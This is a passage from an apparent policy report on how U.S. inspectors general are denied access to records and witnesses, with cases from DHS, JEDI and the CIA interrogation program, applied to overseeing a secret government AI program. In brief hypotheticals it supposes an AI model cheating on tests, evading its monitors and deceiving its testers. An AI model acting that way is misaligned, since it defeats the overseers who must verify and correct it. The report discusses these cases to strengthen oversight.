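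An agency head can also often protect secrets without stopping a whole audit. An IG checking whether developers tested a model properly would seldom need to know which human source supplied some of its training data. The Defense statute allows the Secretary to bar access to information without stopping the audit, so the Secretary could withhold just the source's name. The statutes for the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA Director have the stricter test but don't mention this option. They do allow an IG's reports to protect sources and methods, which should address much of the concern about secrecy.

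The power may also work as a threat even if nobody uses it. According to Senator Duckworth, Noem's general counsel reminded the IG's office of this power. The general counsel also asked for a list of every open audit, inspection and criminal investigation, according to a news report republished by Duckworth's office (2026). The Department replied that Duckworth was objecting to a cabinet secretary's use of existing law. Mark Greenblatt, a former IG of the Interior Department, accepted in his *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats* that the Secretary could stop particular investigations, but argued that such threats "strike at the core of inspector general independence".

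Despite the threats, the office's head, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress just before Noem lost her post in March 2026 that the Department had "systematically obstructed" his work, CNN (2026) reported. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, promised to do everything the law required of him, which does not rule out using the power to stop audits. It is much harder to see whether the threats affected which audits the office chose to open. If an IG quietly drops an idea for an audit after being reminded of that power, the agency head has not prohibited anything, so the deadlines for informing Congress never start.

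## How is access refused without a formal order?

A department can keep an inspector general (IG) away from its records without forbidding an audit. Its officials can answer requests late, attach conditions that the IG can't accept, or not reply. An IG can't subpoena a federal agency for documents, so the usual remedy is to complain to the agency head. At most departments, the head has no deadline for answering that complaint, and Congress may learn of it only from the IG's next semiannual report.

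### Eleven denials at Homeland Security

On 2 March 2026, Joseph Cuffari, the IG of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees to say that the Department had obstructed his work. He attached a list of eleven "unreasonable" denials of access. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, released the letter and the list.

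Nine of the denials concerned databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had let Cuffari's office use its main enforcement database for about ten years to conduct audits and decide what to audit next. ICE revoked that access on 19 November 2025 at the request of Customs and Border Protection (CBP). In September, the Department had also ended investigators' standing access to a database of employees and contractors eligible for classified information. Investigators then had to request access case by case, and each request risked revealing whom they were investigating.

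The Department sometimes offered part of the data. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied extracts from Secure Flight, its system for screening passengers' names, but the auditors couldn't validate them without the database. CBP would provide only predefined extracts from its portal on arrests, detentions and releases. Auditors can't easily tell what an agency has left out of an extract.

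Cuffari thought the worst obstruction was in a criminal investigation with national security implications, which another law enforcement agency had asked his office to join. On 3 April 2025, his office requested access to a counterintelligence database run by the Department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. In July, the Department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. Cuffari's office obtained the authorization on 5 September, but the intelligence office still refused. The Department's conditions would have required investigators to reveal case details to people who might be connected to the allegations. The intelligence office also withheld the database from an audit of its own counterintelligence investigations.

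The last two denials concerned compartmented programs at other intelligence agencies. The agency that owns the information decides whether to admit someone from Homeland Security, and the Department's intelligence office then carries out the read-in, which Cuffari called a "purely ministerial" step. One agency had approved Cuffari for a program relevant to his review of how the Secret Service handles threat intelligence, which he opened after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. But the intelligence office had refused to read him in since September 2025. It also refused to read in members of his staff whom a second agency had approved on 3 November for the criminal investigation.

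If Secretary Kristi Noem had formally blocked access, Congress should have received her reasons within about five weeks. Without a formal order, the committees received Cuffari's letter eleven months after he requested the counterintelligence database. He had complained to Noem in December 2025, and her general counsel had replied on 30 January. It is not clear that Cuffari was required to write to the committees. He cited a reporting requirement in an appropriations law that he acknowledged was "technically" no longer in effect, but said he had an inherent duty to tell Congress.

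### The Department's answer

The general counsel, James Percival, wrote in January that the Department would not provide the records until Cuffari justified his requests under a framework of "six distinct variables". Cuffari replied that the framework was "manufactured and confusing" and did not come from the Inspector General Act. Percival also accused the office of seeking "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to every system, which Cuffari denied.

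Percival warned that a complaint to Congress would be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Announces Investigation of Potential Obstruction of DHS Inspector General’s Oversight*. Peters called this a threat. But Percival's assistant had asked Cuffari to include the general counsel's letter if he wrote to Congress. Percival may therefore have been preparing a defense as much as trying to keep Cuffari quiet.

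Noem told the House Judiciary Committee on 4 March that Cuffari could see anything if he provided a "scoping memo" explaining what he wanted. The Department added that much of the information on its classified servers belonged to other intelligence agencies and that nobody could see it without a need to know. Both statements appear in QOSHE's *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), reposted from The Hill.

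The need to protect another agency's secrets doesn't explain the refused read-ins, since the agencies that owned the secrets had already agreed to them. That need is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to restrict access to databases on routine immigration enforcement. Cuffari's office already gives the Department written notice of the subject, scope and objective of every audit, but not of criminal investigations, where notice could alert a suspect. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, told The Hill that he had never given his department a scoping memo for an investigation.

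In a letter to Senator Duckworth, quoted in Blaze Media's *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law* (2026), Percival defended Noem's request for a list of all of Cuffari's open cases. He argued that a Secretary can't decide whether to stop an investigation without knowing it exists, so the statute must imply a right to the list.

Percival's argument has some logic, but it would require an IG to tell a Secretary about a criminal investigation of the Secretary's own conduct. As Greenblatt pointed out, IGs almost always announce audits to agency leaders anyway, so Noem stood to learn mainly about the criminal cases. The Daily Beast reported that Cuffari eventually handed over the list.

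### A finished audit that TSA couldn't read

The Department also obstructed an audit after Cuffari's staff had done the testing. Undercover investigators had tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners and found serious weaknesses. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department raised the classification of a key finding to Top Secret and, on 18 September 2025, limited access to 13 people. They were three members of Congress, two of Cuffari's employees, seven people at the Department and one in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders, who would have to fix the problem, were not among them.

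Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. The Department had 90 days to say whether it accepted the recommendations, but it had not done so by late March. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his auditors could discuss the findings with TSA, and got no answer. Noem testified that the Department had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari wrote on 4 March that nobody had sent him any evidence of this.

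Nobody had stopped the audit, so the Department could truthfully say Noem had never used her prohibition power. But the restriction kept the auditors from getting anything fixed and from discussing the substance of their findings with most of Congress.

### What has happened since

Congress reacted quickly to Cuffari's letter. At a hearing on 3 March, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, accused the Department of "stonewalling" and said he would obstruct Senate business until it answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). Peters ordered an investigation by the committee's minority staff, who normally can't issue subpoenas without majority support.

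By then a lapse in the Department's funding was interrupting the work. Cuffari's office had paused about 85% of its audits and reviews by April, including audits of contracting, according to a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). Criminal investigators kept working without pay. Cuffari had also postponed negotiations over access problems beyond the eleven until funding resumed.

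The office has since resumed at least some of its work. In June it announced reviews of deaths and the use of force in immigration detention. On 1 July it opened a review of how the Department reassigned senior staff under Noem, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem*. It was still publishing critical audits in November, when *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on lapses at about 20 airports.

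No public record seems to show whether the Department has restored the lost access or completed the two read-ins. The eleven denials were only part of the problem. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (2026) reported that the Department had delayed or denied more than 20 requests in six months of 2025, sometimes citing only "management preference". Such resistance can also discourage auditors from starting projects. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had skipped a couple of projects that year because they "were not going to go anywhere".

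Cuffari is an imperfect witness. In 2024, a panel of IGs and other federal investigative officials found that he had abused his authority, mostly in connection with an outside investigation of former employees who had questioned his qualifications. His office had also failed to use its right to complain. SC Media reported that in April 2022 the office drafted an alert telling Congress that the Secret Service was obstructing its requests, but never sent it. Still, his list includes dates and the names of the databases, and the Department has mostly defended its refusals instead of denying them. The friction also predates Noem. Grassley and Loudermilk (2024) raised Cuffari's complaints about access with her predecessor, Alejandro Mayorkas.

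### The Justice Department's legal opinion

An agency's lawyers can also argue that another law bars the IG from seeing certain records. Until 2010, the FBI gave the Justice Department's IG the records he asked for, including grand jury material, wiretap intercepts and consumer credit information. That year its lawyers decided that the laws protecting these three kinds of records might apply to the IG, and the FBI began checking files for such records before handing anything over. When the IG needed them for a particular review, the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General gave permission, so he got them, but late and only with the approval of officials he was supposed to oversee.

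On 20 July 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. The Inspector General Act gave IGs access to "all records", but the office concluded that these words were too general to override the three more specific laws. Under the opinion, the Department could share the protected material for most reviews, such as those that would help its leaders supervise law enforcement, but not all. Other agencies could then look for secrecy laws of their own to cite as grounds for withholding records.

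Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, which established that an IG's right of access overrides other laws unless Congress expressly says otherwise. Grand jury material is a partial exception, because every IG except the Justice Department's needs the Attorney General's approval to see it. The act also requires semiannual reports to describe cases in which an agency restricted or significantly delayed access.

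The 2016 act strengthened the access rights of the Defense IG and the separate IGs at the National Security Agency and the other defense intelligence agencies. It did not change the rights of the CIA and Intelligence Community IGs, whose own statutes don't say that their access overrides other laws. A CIA lawyer could therefore still try the 2015 argument, perhaps by claiming that a law on intercepted communications bars an auditor from seeing a model's training data.

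At Homeland Security, Cuffari could cite the 2016 act, and he noted that Percival's letter named no law that expressly limited his access. That gave him the better legal argument, but he still didn't get access to the databases.

### The JEDI cloud contract

When the Defense Department's IG reviewed the JEDI contract, it could see the contract records but couldn't get answers from witnesses. JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, was a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Department awarded it to Microsoft in October 2019, after President Trump had publicly raised complaints about the competition, in which Amazon had been the favorite. The IG examined, among other things, whether the White House had influenced the choice.

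The White House asserted the presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential exchanges between a President and close advisers. Lawyers from the Defense Department's Office of General Counsel told several witnesses not to answer questions about communications between the White House and department officials. After months of discussion, White House lawyers offered written answers to some questions, but would not promise which ones. The IG's office declined, partly because accepting the offer would have delayed the review further.

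In its April 2020 report, the office found that the award was consistent with the law and that superiors had not pressured the officials who chose Microsoft. But it could not determine the full extent of White House contact with the Department's leaders. The first two findings are fairly reassuring about the award itself, though less informative about what happened at levels above the people who scored the bids, which the privilege covered. Because the Secretary of Defense had not prohibited anything, he did not have to give Congress a statement of reasons.

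### The same tactics in an AI program

Suppose an IG wants to know whether developers tested a secret model properly before an agency began using it. The agency might offer a table of evaluation results but not the full test transcripts. The table could be accurate but leave out failed runs, or not show that the model had found a way to cheat. GAO had a comparable problem when it tried to find out which government systems the staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had entered. GAO reviewed six agencies but couldn't establish the full extent of the access because agencies withheld records (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

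Compute records show which processors were running, when, and for whom. An IG with standing access to them might notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned. If the agency revoked that access, as ICE did with its database, the IG would have to request records for particular dates. The IG would need to suspect something already to make such a request, and the request would warn the program's managers.

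Delay may do the most damage to model logs, which record what a model was asked and what it did. Logs can take up a lot of space, so a developer might routinely delete them after, say, 30 days. If a dispute took six weeks to reach the Secretary of Defense, the logs would be gone by then. DHS OIG (2022) told Congress that the Secret Service had erased many text messages from 5 and 6 January 2021, around the attack on the Capitol, after Cuffari's office requested electronic communications. The Department attributed the loss to a program to replace devices.

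A model might also use one agency's data and another's computers. The owner of the data could approve an auditor while the security office at the computing site never read the auditor in. If the audit went ahead and found that the model could evade its monitors, officials could put that finding in a smaller compartment, and the engineers who needed to fix the problem might not be allowed to see it.

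The JEDI precedent matters most if the White House is closely involved, as it probably would be in a national AGI project. An IG might obtain every test result and learn that the model had failed, but still not be able to find out who in the White House knew this and pressed the agency to use it anyway.

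## What did the CIA's inspector general achieve on detention and interrogation?

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general (IG) from 2002 to 2009, reviewed a compartmented program in which officers held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated them. The CIA's leaders wanted to keep the program, but the agency still gave him documents, witnesses and even videotapes. He got most of what the IGs in the Homeland Security and JEDI cases lacked, and his review is the fullest public record of an IG at work inside a compartmented program. After he finished in 2004, the CIA suspended its harshest interrogation methods for a time, but it resumed them with new legal approval and last used them in November 2007.

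### How Helgerson learned of the program

On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing terrorist threat. The agency's first major prisoner was Abu Zubaydah, an al-Qaeda suspect captured in March 2002. Officers became convinced he was withholding information about coming attacks, and two contract psychologists drew up a list of harsher methods, which the CIA called enhanced interrogation techniques.

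On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that using ten interrogation techniques on Abu Zubaydah would not break the law against torture. They included pushing him into a flexible wall, shutting him in a small box and keeping him awake for up to 11 days. The most severe was waterboarding, in which an interrogator covers a bound prisoner's mouth and nose with a cloth and pours water over it to make him feel that he is drowning.

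The head of the CIA's clandestine operations told Helgerson's office about the program in November 2002. A prisoner had just died, probably of cold, after officers left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later spent years on its own study of the program. The full *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) runs to more than 6,700 pages and remains classified, but the committee released a summary in December 2014. According to the main findings, reproduced in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, the CIA didn't brief its IG until after the death, by which time it had held at least 22 people at two sites. On White House instructions, the Secretaries of State and Defense weren't briefed on the details until September 2003, even later than the IG.

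In January 2003, the same CIA official passed on allegations that officers had used unauthorized methods on Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a prisoner at another site, and asked the IG's office to investigate. The office heard separately that some employees feared the program was violating human rights. Helgerson opened a broad review that month, which led to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), usually called the special review.

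The deputy IG led a team of 12 that included investigators, a lawyer and an auditor. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, they obtained more than 38,000 pages of documents and interviewed over 100 people, including the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its general counsel. They also visited the interrogation sites. An IG with only two people given access to the program could not have done a review this large.

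### What the special review found

Interrogators had videotaped some of their sessions, partly to document Abu Zubaydah's medical care in case he died of the wounds he suffered during his capture. In late 2002, a lawyer from the CIA's Office of General Counsel watched the 92 tapes and reported that the interrogations matched the Justice Department's guidance and the written record.

Helgerson's staff watched the tapes in May 2003 and disagreed. They counted 83 applications of the waterboard, most shorter than ten seconds. The Justice Department had approved the controlled use of a small amount of water, but the interrogators had continuously poured large volumes. One of the psychologists said the CIA's version was different because it was "for real". Eleven tapes were blank, two were nearly blank and two were broken. The staff also compared the tapes with logs and cables and found a 21-hour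 gap in the recordings, which covered two waterboard sessions.

The lawyer came from the office that had obtained the legal opinion, which may be why only the IG's staff reported the difference. The episode is probably the best evidence for having an IG, since the CIA had already checked the tapes and found nothing wrong.

The CIA inspector general found that interrogators had used the waterboard on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, 183 times in March 2003, counting each application of water rather than each session. Interrogators had also kept one prisoner awake for 180 hours. The Justice Department's opinion allowing the techniques rested partly on the CIA's assurance that any repetition would "not be substantial". The CIA's general counsel told the inspector general's office that the Attorney General knew of 119 applications to one prisoner and still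 considered them within the opinion.

The CIA's own doctors told the review team that nobody had consulted them when the agency first weighed the risks. They saw no reason in advance to believe that waterboarding detainees this often and this intensely was safe or would work. They also thought the CIA had probably misrepresented the expertise of the psychologists, which came from a military course that trains American personnel to resist interrogation.

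Some of what the team found went beyond anything the Justice Department had approved:

- Around the end of December 2002, an officer without interrogation training racked an unloaded handgun near al-Nashiri's head and, probably on the same day, revved a power drill while he stood naked and hooded.
- One experienced interrogator said that colleagues had threatened to kill Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's children if anything else happened in the United States.
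- At another site, officers staged an execution by firing a gun outside an interrogation room. They then led the prisoner past a guard who was dressed as a hooded detainee and lying on the ground as if dead.
- An officer pressed on a prisoner's carotid artery until he began to pass out, shook him awake, and did it twice more.

Witnesses disputed some allegations of this kind, and the IG's office found many too ambiguous to settle. It opened separate investigations of the most serious incidents.

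Helgerson blamed managers as much as interrogators. The CIA issued no formal guidelines until January 2003, after many of the unauthorized acts had taken place. Analysts at headquarters sometimes guessed what a prisoner ought to know, and assumed he was resisting when he didn't tell them. Before Abu Zubaydah's last waterboarding, his interrogators thought he was cooperating and wanted to stop, but headquarters overruled them.

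Helgerson had "no doubt" that the program's detention and questioning of terrorists had produced useful intelligence. But he thought it was much harder to tell what the harsh techniques had added, and he found no evidence that the plots prisoners described were imminent.

### What the CIA told its inspector general

The Senate committee concluded that the CIA had "avoided, resisted, and otherwise impeded" Helgerson's oversight. Reuters reported the committee's finding that CIA personnel gave his office inaccurate information about how the program worked and how effective the techniques were. The special review included some of this inaccurate information, which has not been corrected.

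One of the review's errors is easy to see from the dates. It credits Khalid Sheikh Mohammed with information that helped lead to the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, an al-Qaeda operative in the United States, but the FBI had arrested al-Marri in December 2001, more than a year before the CIA captured Mohammed. Even an IG with full access to an agency's files can repeat a false claim that the agency's officers put in them.

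Senior officials also pressed Helgerson to change his conclusions. The head of clandestine operations thought the draft should have said that the program had "thwarted attacks and saved lives", and the general counsel complained of an "imbalanced and inaccurate picture". The Torture Database's *Special Review* lists letters in which the CIA's lawyers and the Justice Department discussed changes to the review.

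In its formal reply to the Senate Intelligence Committee, written in 2013 and released alongside the summary, the CIA accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had often failed to hold people accountable. It denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled the rest of the government. In a covering memo, John Brennan, then CIA director, declined to debate decisions made under an earlier administration. He wrote that his job was to review the agency's performance and to strengthen the conduct and oversight of its covert action programs in general. The committee's Republicans published a long dissent, which included a section on the finding about the inspector general.

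The committee's criticism seems right about the program's first months and about the quality of what officers told the IG's staff, but it is less convincing about Helgerson's access to records. He received tens of thousands of pages, along with recordings of the conduct he was investigating, which few IGs who complain of obstruction have received.

### What changed after May 2004

Helgerson completed the review on 7 May 2004. Ten days later, his office sent it to Brent Scowcroft, chairman of the Intelligence Oversight Board (CIA Office of Inspector General, *Letter re Final Report of Special Review*, 2004). The board advises the President on whether intelligence activities are lawful.

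The recommendations remain largely secret, but the Senate committee described two. The first was that the CIA seek an updated legal opinion. Helgerson had pointed out that the 2002 opinion dealt only with torture and didn't consider whether the techniques were "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment, which the Convention against Torture also forbids. The CIA suspended the techniques in mid-2004 while it sought new advice.

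In May 2005, the Office of Legal Counsel issued opinions that addressed the missing question and again approved the techniques. The opinions relied in part on CIA claims about effectiveness that the Senate committee later judged inaccurate. The executive branch closed the gap Helgerson had found in the program's legal basis by writing a more thorough defense of the same conduct.

His second recommendation, a review of how well each technique worked, produced even less. The CIA instead asked two outsiders to examine the whole program. One admitted lacking the expertise to judge the techniques, relied heavily on facts from the officers running the program, and called it a "great success". The other concluded there was no objective way to answer the question.

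Congress also had trouble following up. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, then the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, recalled in *Additional Views* that he asked in 2005 for more than 100 documents Helgerson had cited, and that the CIA refused. He could at least identify which documents to request because of Helgerson's review.

It is hard to say how much Helgerson contributed to the program's end. The last waterboarding the CIA has acknowledged took place in March 2003, 14 months before he finished his special review. The Senate committee attributed the program's decline to press disclosures, foreign governments that no longer wanted to host prisons, and legal and oversight concerns. The CIA took in only six new prisoners after 2004. It last used the enhanced techniques on 8 November 2007, three and a half years after the review, and held nobody after April 2008.

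Few people faced consequences. In September 2003 the Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone over the handgun and the drill, and left the matter to the CIA. Senior CIA leaders twice overruled the IG's recommendations on accountability. In the case of the prisoner who died of cold, headquarters decided not to discipline an officer because the agency had been "motivated to extract any and all operational information" at the time. In the other, a wrongful detention, the director held that mistakes were to be expected in intelligence work. A jury convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting a prisoner who died at an Afghan base in June 2003, but the assault was outside the main program.

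The public waited five years for the special review. The CIA's first release withheld most of the text, including every recommendation. A much fuller version came out on 24 August 2009 in response to a request from the American Civil Liberties Union, whose *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009) reproduces it with supporting documents. President Barack Obama had already banned the techniques that January. On the day of the release, the Attorney General asked John Durham, a federal prosecutor, to investigate whether interrogators had broken the law. Durham's inquiry ended in 2012 without charges.

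### The director investigates the inspector general

In 2005 Porter Goss, Tenet's successor as director, asked Helgerson in writing not to start any more reviews of the program until he had finished those under way. Because this was a request, not a formal prohibition, Goss presumably did not have to explain it to Congress.

Michael Hayden, the next director, went further and ordered a review of the IG's office in 2007. Robert Deitz, a lawyer and close adviser to Hayden, led the review. The Senate committee called it unprecedented and linked it to the office's inquiries into detention and interrogation. CIA officers had complained that Helgerson's investigations were slow and unfair, and that his staff behaved like prosecutors.

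In early 2008, Hayden told employees that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office and an official to check the quality of its work. These changes were not unreasonable in themselves, since people under investigation deserve fair treatment and an IG's office can make mistakes. But the complaints came from an agency with an obvious interest in a more lenient IG, and the director who acted on them was also defending the program to Congress. An outside body could have examined the complaints without that conflict of interest.

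Hayden could not have removed Helgerson, because only the President can remove the CIA's inspector general. Helgerson stayed in the post until he retired in 2009. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the inquiry made his staff more cautious before then.

### The search of the Senate's computers

The program led to a second confrontation several years after it ended, over the Senate's study of it. When the committee began its work in 2009, the CIA set up a computer network in one of its own buildings where Senate staff could read the documents, with separate drives for the committee's work. In letters that June, the committee and CIA director Leon Panetta discussed limits on the agency's access to those drives, but they never signed a final agreement.

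Meanwhile, CIA employees had been writing internal summaries of the same documents. These summaries, later known as the Panetta Review, were privileged in the agency's view, and it had not meant the committee to see them. After the committee requested a copy in November 2013, CIA staff began to suspect that the committee already had one. Between 9 and 12 January 2014, two CIA lawyers had three technicians search the drive used by the committee's Democratic majority, where they found the summaries.

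Brennan ordered a halt on 14 January and the next day told the committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, about the discovery. But the CIA's Office of Security continued and reconstructed some emails between Senate staff. On 7 February, the CIA's acting general counsel reported to the Justice Department that Senate staff might have committed a crime.

Feinstein described the intrusion in a Senate floor speech on 11 March (Feinstein 2014, *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report*). The same day, Brennan predicted that people who alleged "tremendous" spying and hacking would be proved wrong (Welna 2014).

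By then David Buckley, the CIA's IG since 2010, was already investigating, and he finished on 18 July. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) concluded that all five employees had improperly entered the committee's drives, and that the three technicians had shown a "lack of candor" when his staff first interviewed them. It also found no factual basis for the report that Senate staff had committed a crime. Buckley found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the lawyers' request to the agency's computer monitoring team, or known about it when they made it.

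The Justice Department declined to bring charges. Brennan apologized to Feinstein and her Republican counterpart and set up a board to consider discipline, according to PBS's *CIA director apologizes Senate computer searches*. VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate* later published an apology that Brennan had drafted but never sent.

The board reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Buckley. Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, chaired the board, and its other members were a former White House counsel and three CIA officers. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) recommended no discipline for any of the five.

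| Issue | Buckley's finding | The board's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Senate | The 2009 letters created a "common understanding" that limited CIA access | No common understanding covered a suspected security breach |
| Search of the committee's drive | Improper | Reasonable in a situation without clear rules |
| Technicians' first interviews | Lacked candor | No adequate evidence of this |
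| Report of a crime by Senate staff | Based on inaccurate information from the two lawyers | The Office of Security's team supplied the factual basis |

The board had some good arguments. CIA staff had searched the committee's side of the network before, sometimes because Senate staff had asked them to. Buckley's office had kept no recordings or transcripts of its interviews, so the board couldn't check whether the technicians had dodged a question or never been asked it, and it advised the office to keep better records. The board accepted that CIA staff had improperly read five Senate emails, but blamed poor communication.

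But the board was in an awkward position to judge Brennan's role, because he had appointed its members and they reported to him. One of the people under review said that Brennan himself had wanted to be "completely sure" about the documents and had repeated the instruction three times. The board attributed this to a misunderstanding about how intrusive the search would be, and it may well have been right.

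Buckley left at the end of January 2015, about two weeks after the CIA published the board's report. The CIA said he was leaving for the private sector, and there is no good evidence that anyone forced him out. His deputy, Christopher Sharpley, ran the office for years as acting IG. President Trump nominated Sharpley for the permanent job in 2017, but the nomination failed after former employees accused him of retaliating against whistleblowers, which he denied. The CIA had no confirmed IG for more than six years, until the Senate approved Robin Ashton in June 2021.

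During the vacancy, the office lost its only copy of the full Senate study, the most detailed account of how the CIA had dealt with its own IG. The Independent reported that in the summer of 2015, staff deleted the computer file and then destroyed the disk that also held the study. Justice Department lawyers had assured a federal judge that the government was preserving its copies. The office called the loss a mistake.

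### Why another inspector general might do worse

Helgerson was determined and knew the agency well, having once run its analysis directorate. He was also lucky in ways that an IG examining a secret AI program might not be.

The CIA's head of operations told the inspector general about the program after a man had died. If an AI model deceived its testers, there would be no death to report, and a manager could more easily decide that the problem was a technical matter for the engineers. The CIA also controlled access to its own program, and its director, George Tenet, never prohibited the review. The White House controlled the access list for the warrantless surveillance program and kept the National Security Agency's inspector general out for ten months.

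Helgerson was also lucky to have the videotapes, which interrogators made for their own purposes and CIA officials destroyed in November 2005. If he had started three years later, he could have read the cables but not checked them against the tapes. An AI developer may keep its logs for a much shorter time.

The inspector general's staff needed little technical skill to count how often an interrogator poured water. They had a written legal opinion that described each technique down to the number of seconds, and could compare it with what they saw. An IG could do something similar with an AI program if its managers had committed in writing to particular tests and limits. Without such a document, the IG would first have to work out what the developers should have done, and the agency could dispute that judgment far more easily.

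## Can inspectors general compel contractors and former officials?

Most of John Helgerson's evidence was inside the CIA, but an inspector general (IG) who reviews a secret AI program may find that a private developer holds the model's weights and training logs and employs most of the people who built it. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the intelligence agencies in June 2026 to buy AI faster and work more with companies. The CIA has set up an office to deal with suppliers and has already been in contact with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX.

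Officials can also leave before an IG interviews them. A federal employee who refuses to talk to an IG can lose their job, but that threat no longer works once they have resigned. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's IG, told senators in 2021 that people had "resigned a few hours before a compelled interview" to avoid his staff, according to FedManager's *Watchdogs Testify Before HSGAC on IG Legislation*. E&E News' *IGs seek subpoena clout* reported that his office also couldn't interview former Attorney General Jeff Sessions in one investigation. *Bernhardt and Zinke inquiries highlight limits of IG reach* (Doyle, 2022) reported that the Interior Department's IG met a "stone wall" when trying to interview the department's two former top officials.

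An IG can sometimes reach a finding without a missing witness's testimony. In a case that E&E News described, investigators established that a political appointee had broken an ethics pledge by meeting a past employer, even though the appointee's former assistant didn't help them. But proving that a meeting took place is easier than proving why an official approved a model that had failed a test, especially if nobody wrote the reason down.

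### Who can compel what

Most IGs can issue documentary subpoenas, which order someone to hand over records, but not testimonial subpoenas, which order someone to give evidence in person. Under the Inspector General Act, they can demand documents, data "in any medium" and physical objects. The Intelligence Community and CIA IGs have almost identical powers under their own statutes. Training logs, test results and model weights on a company's servers should all qualify.

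No IG can subpoena a federal agency, but agencies already have a duty to cooperate. The two intelligence IGs can't issue a subpoena on an intelligence agency's behalf, so the CIA couldn't use its IG to obtain a developer's model weights. The Defense IG, however, does issue subpoenas at the request of the armed services' criminal investigators.

| Inspector general | A company's records | A contractor's current staff | Former officials and former contractor staff |
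|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Subpoena | Testimonial subpoena | Testimonial subpoena |
| Intelligence Community | Subpoena | Right of access; the Director must act against anyone who refuses | No power to compel |
| CIA | Subpoena | Right of access; refusal is grounds for the Director to act | No power to compel |
| Veterans Affairs | Subpoena | Temporary testimonial subpoena power | Temporary testimonial subpoena power |
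| Most others | Subpoena | No power to compel, unless a contract provides it | No power to compel |

Congress gave the Defense IG the power to subpoena testimony in October 2009, three months after the joint report on warrantless surveillance, for which five central figures had declined interviews. Under the U.S. Code, this IG can subpoena any witness the office needs, except federal employees. The IG must notify the Attorney General seven days before issuing the subpoena, but the Attorney General cannot veto it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Subpoena Program Frequently Asked Questions* tells investigators that IG subpoenas "cannot compel testimony". That is true of the subpoenas for documents that investigators normally request, but the statute also allows subpoenas for testimony.

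The Intelligence Community and CIA IGs can question a contractor's current employees, but the threat of dismissal or a lost contract for refusing may be weak if the agency depends on the company. A Director is unlikely to give up the agency's best model because one engineer refuses an interview, but could insist that the company take the engineer off the project. Neither IG can compel an interview with an engineer who has left the company.

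A few other IGs can compel testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) lists the Veterans Affairs IG and a committee of IGs that Congress created to oversee pandemic spending. The Health and Human Services IG can also do so in some circumstances, according to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE).

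The Veterans Affairs IG works under the tightest limits. The IG must give the Attorney General ten days' notice of a subpoena, and the Attorney General can block one that would interfere with an ongoing investigation. The U.S. Code also forbids the IG to delegate the subpoena decision to staff. Congress first set the subpoena power to expire in May 2025, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill (2026) would extend it again, but only to 11 December.

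### The attempt to give every inspector general the power

In March 2021, three House Democrats introduced a bill to let all federal IGs compel testimony from contractors and former employees (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Top Oversight Committee Members Introduce IG Subpoena Authority Act*, 2021). A Senate counterpart would have required an IG to give the Attorney General seven days' notice and consider any objection (U.S. Senate, *IG Testimonial Subpoena Act of 2021*, 2021). That June, the House voted 221 to 182 to pass a broader bill on IGs' independence that included this subpoena power.

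Some members of Congress feared that IGs would abuse the subpoena power, so the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the House bill only with heavy restrictions, set out in its *Inspector General Independence and Empowerment Act* (2022). An IG would first have had to notify the Attorney General and wait up to ten days for a reply. Three other Senate-confirmed IGs, chosen at random from those with suitable clearances, would then have had ten days to vote on the subpoena, or 20 if they asked for more information. The power would have expired on 1 January 2027.

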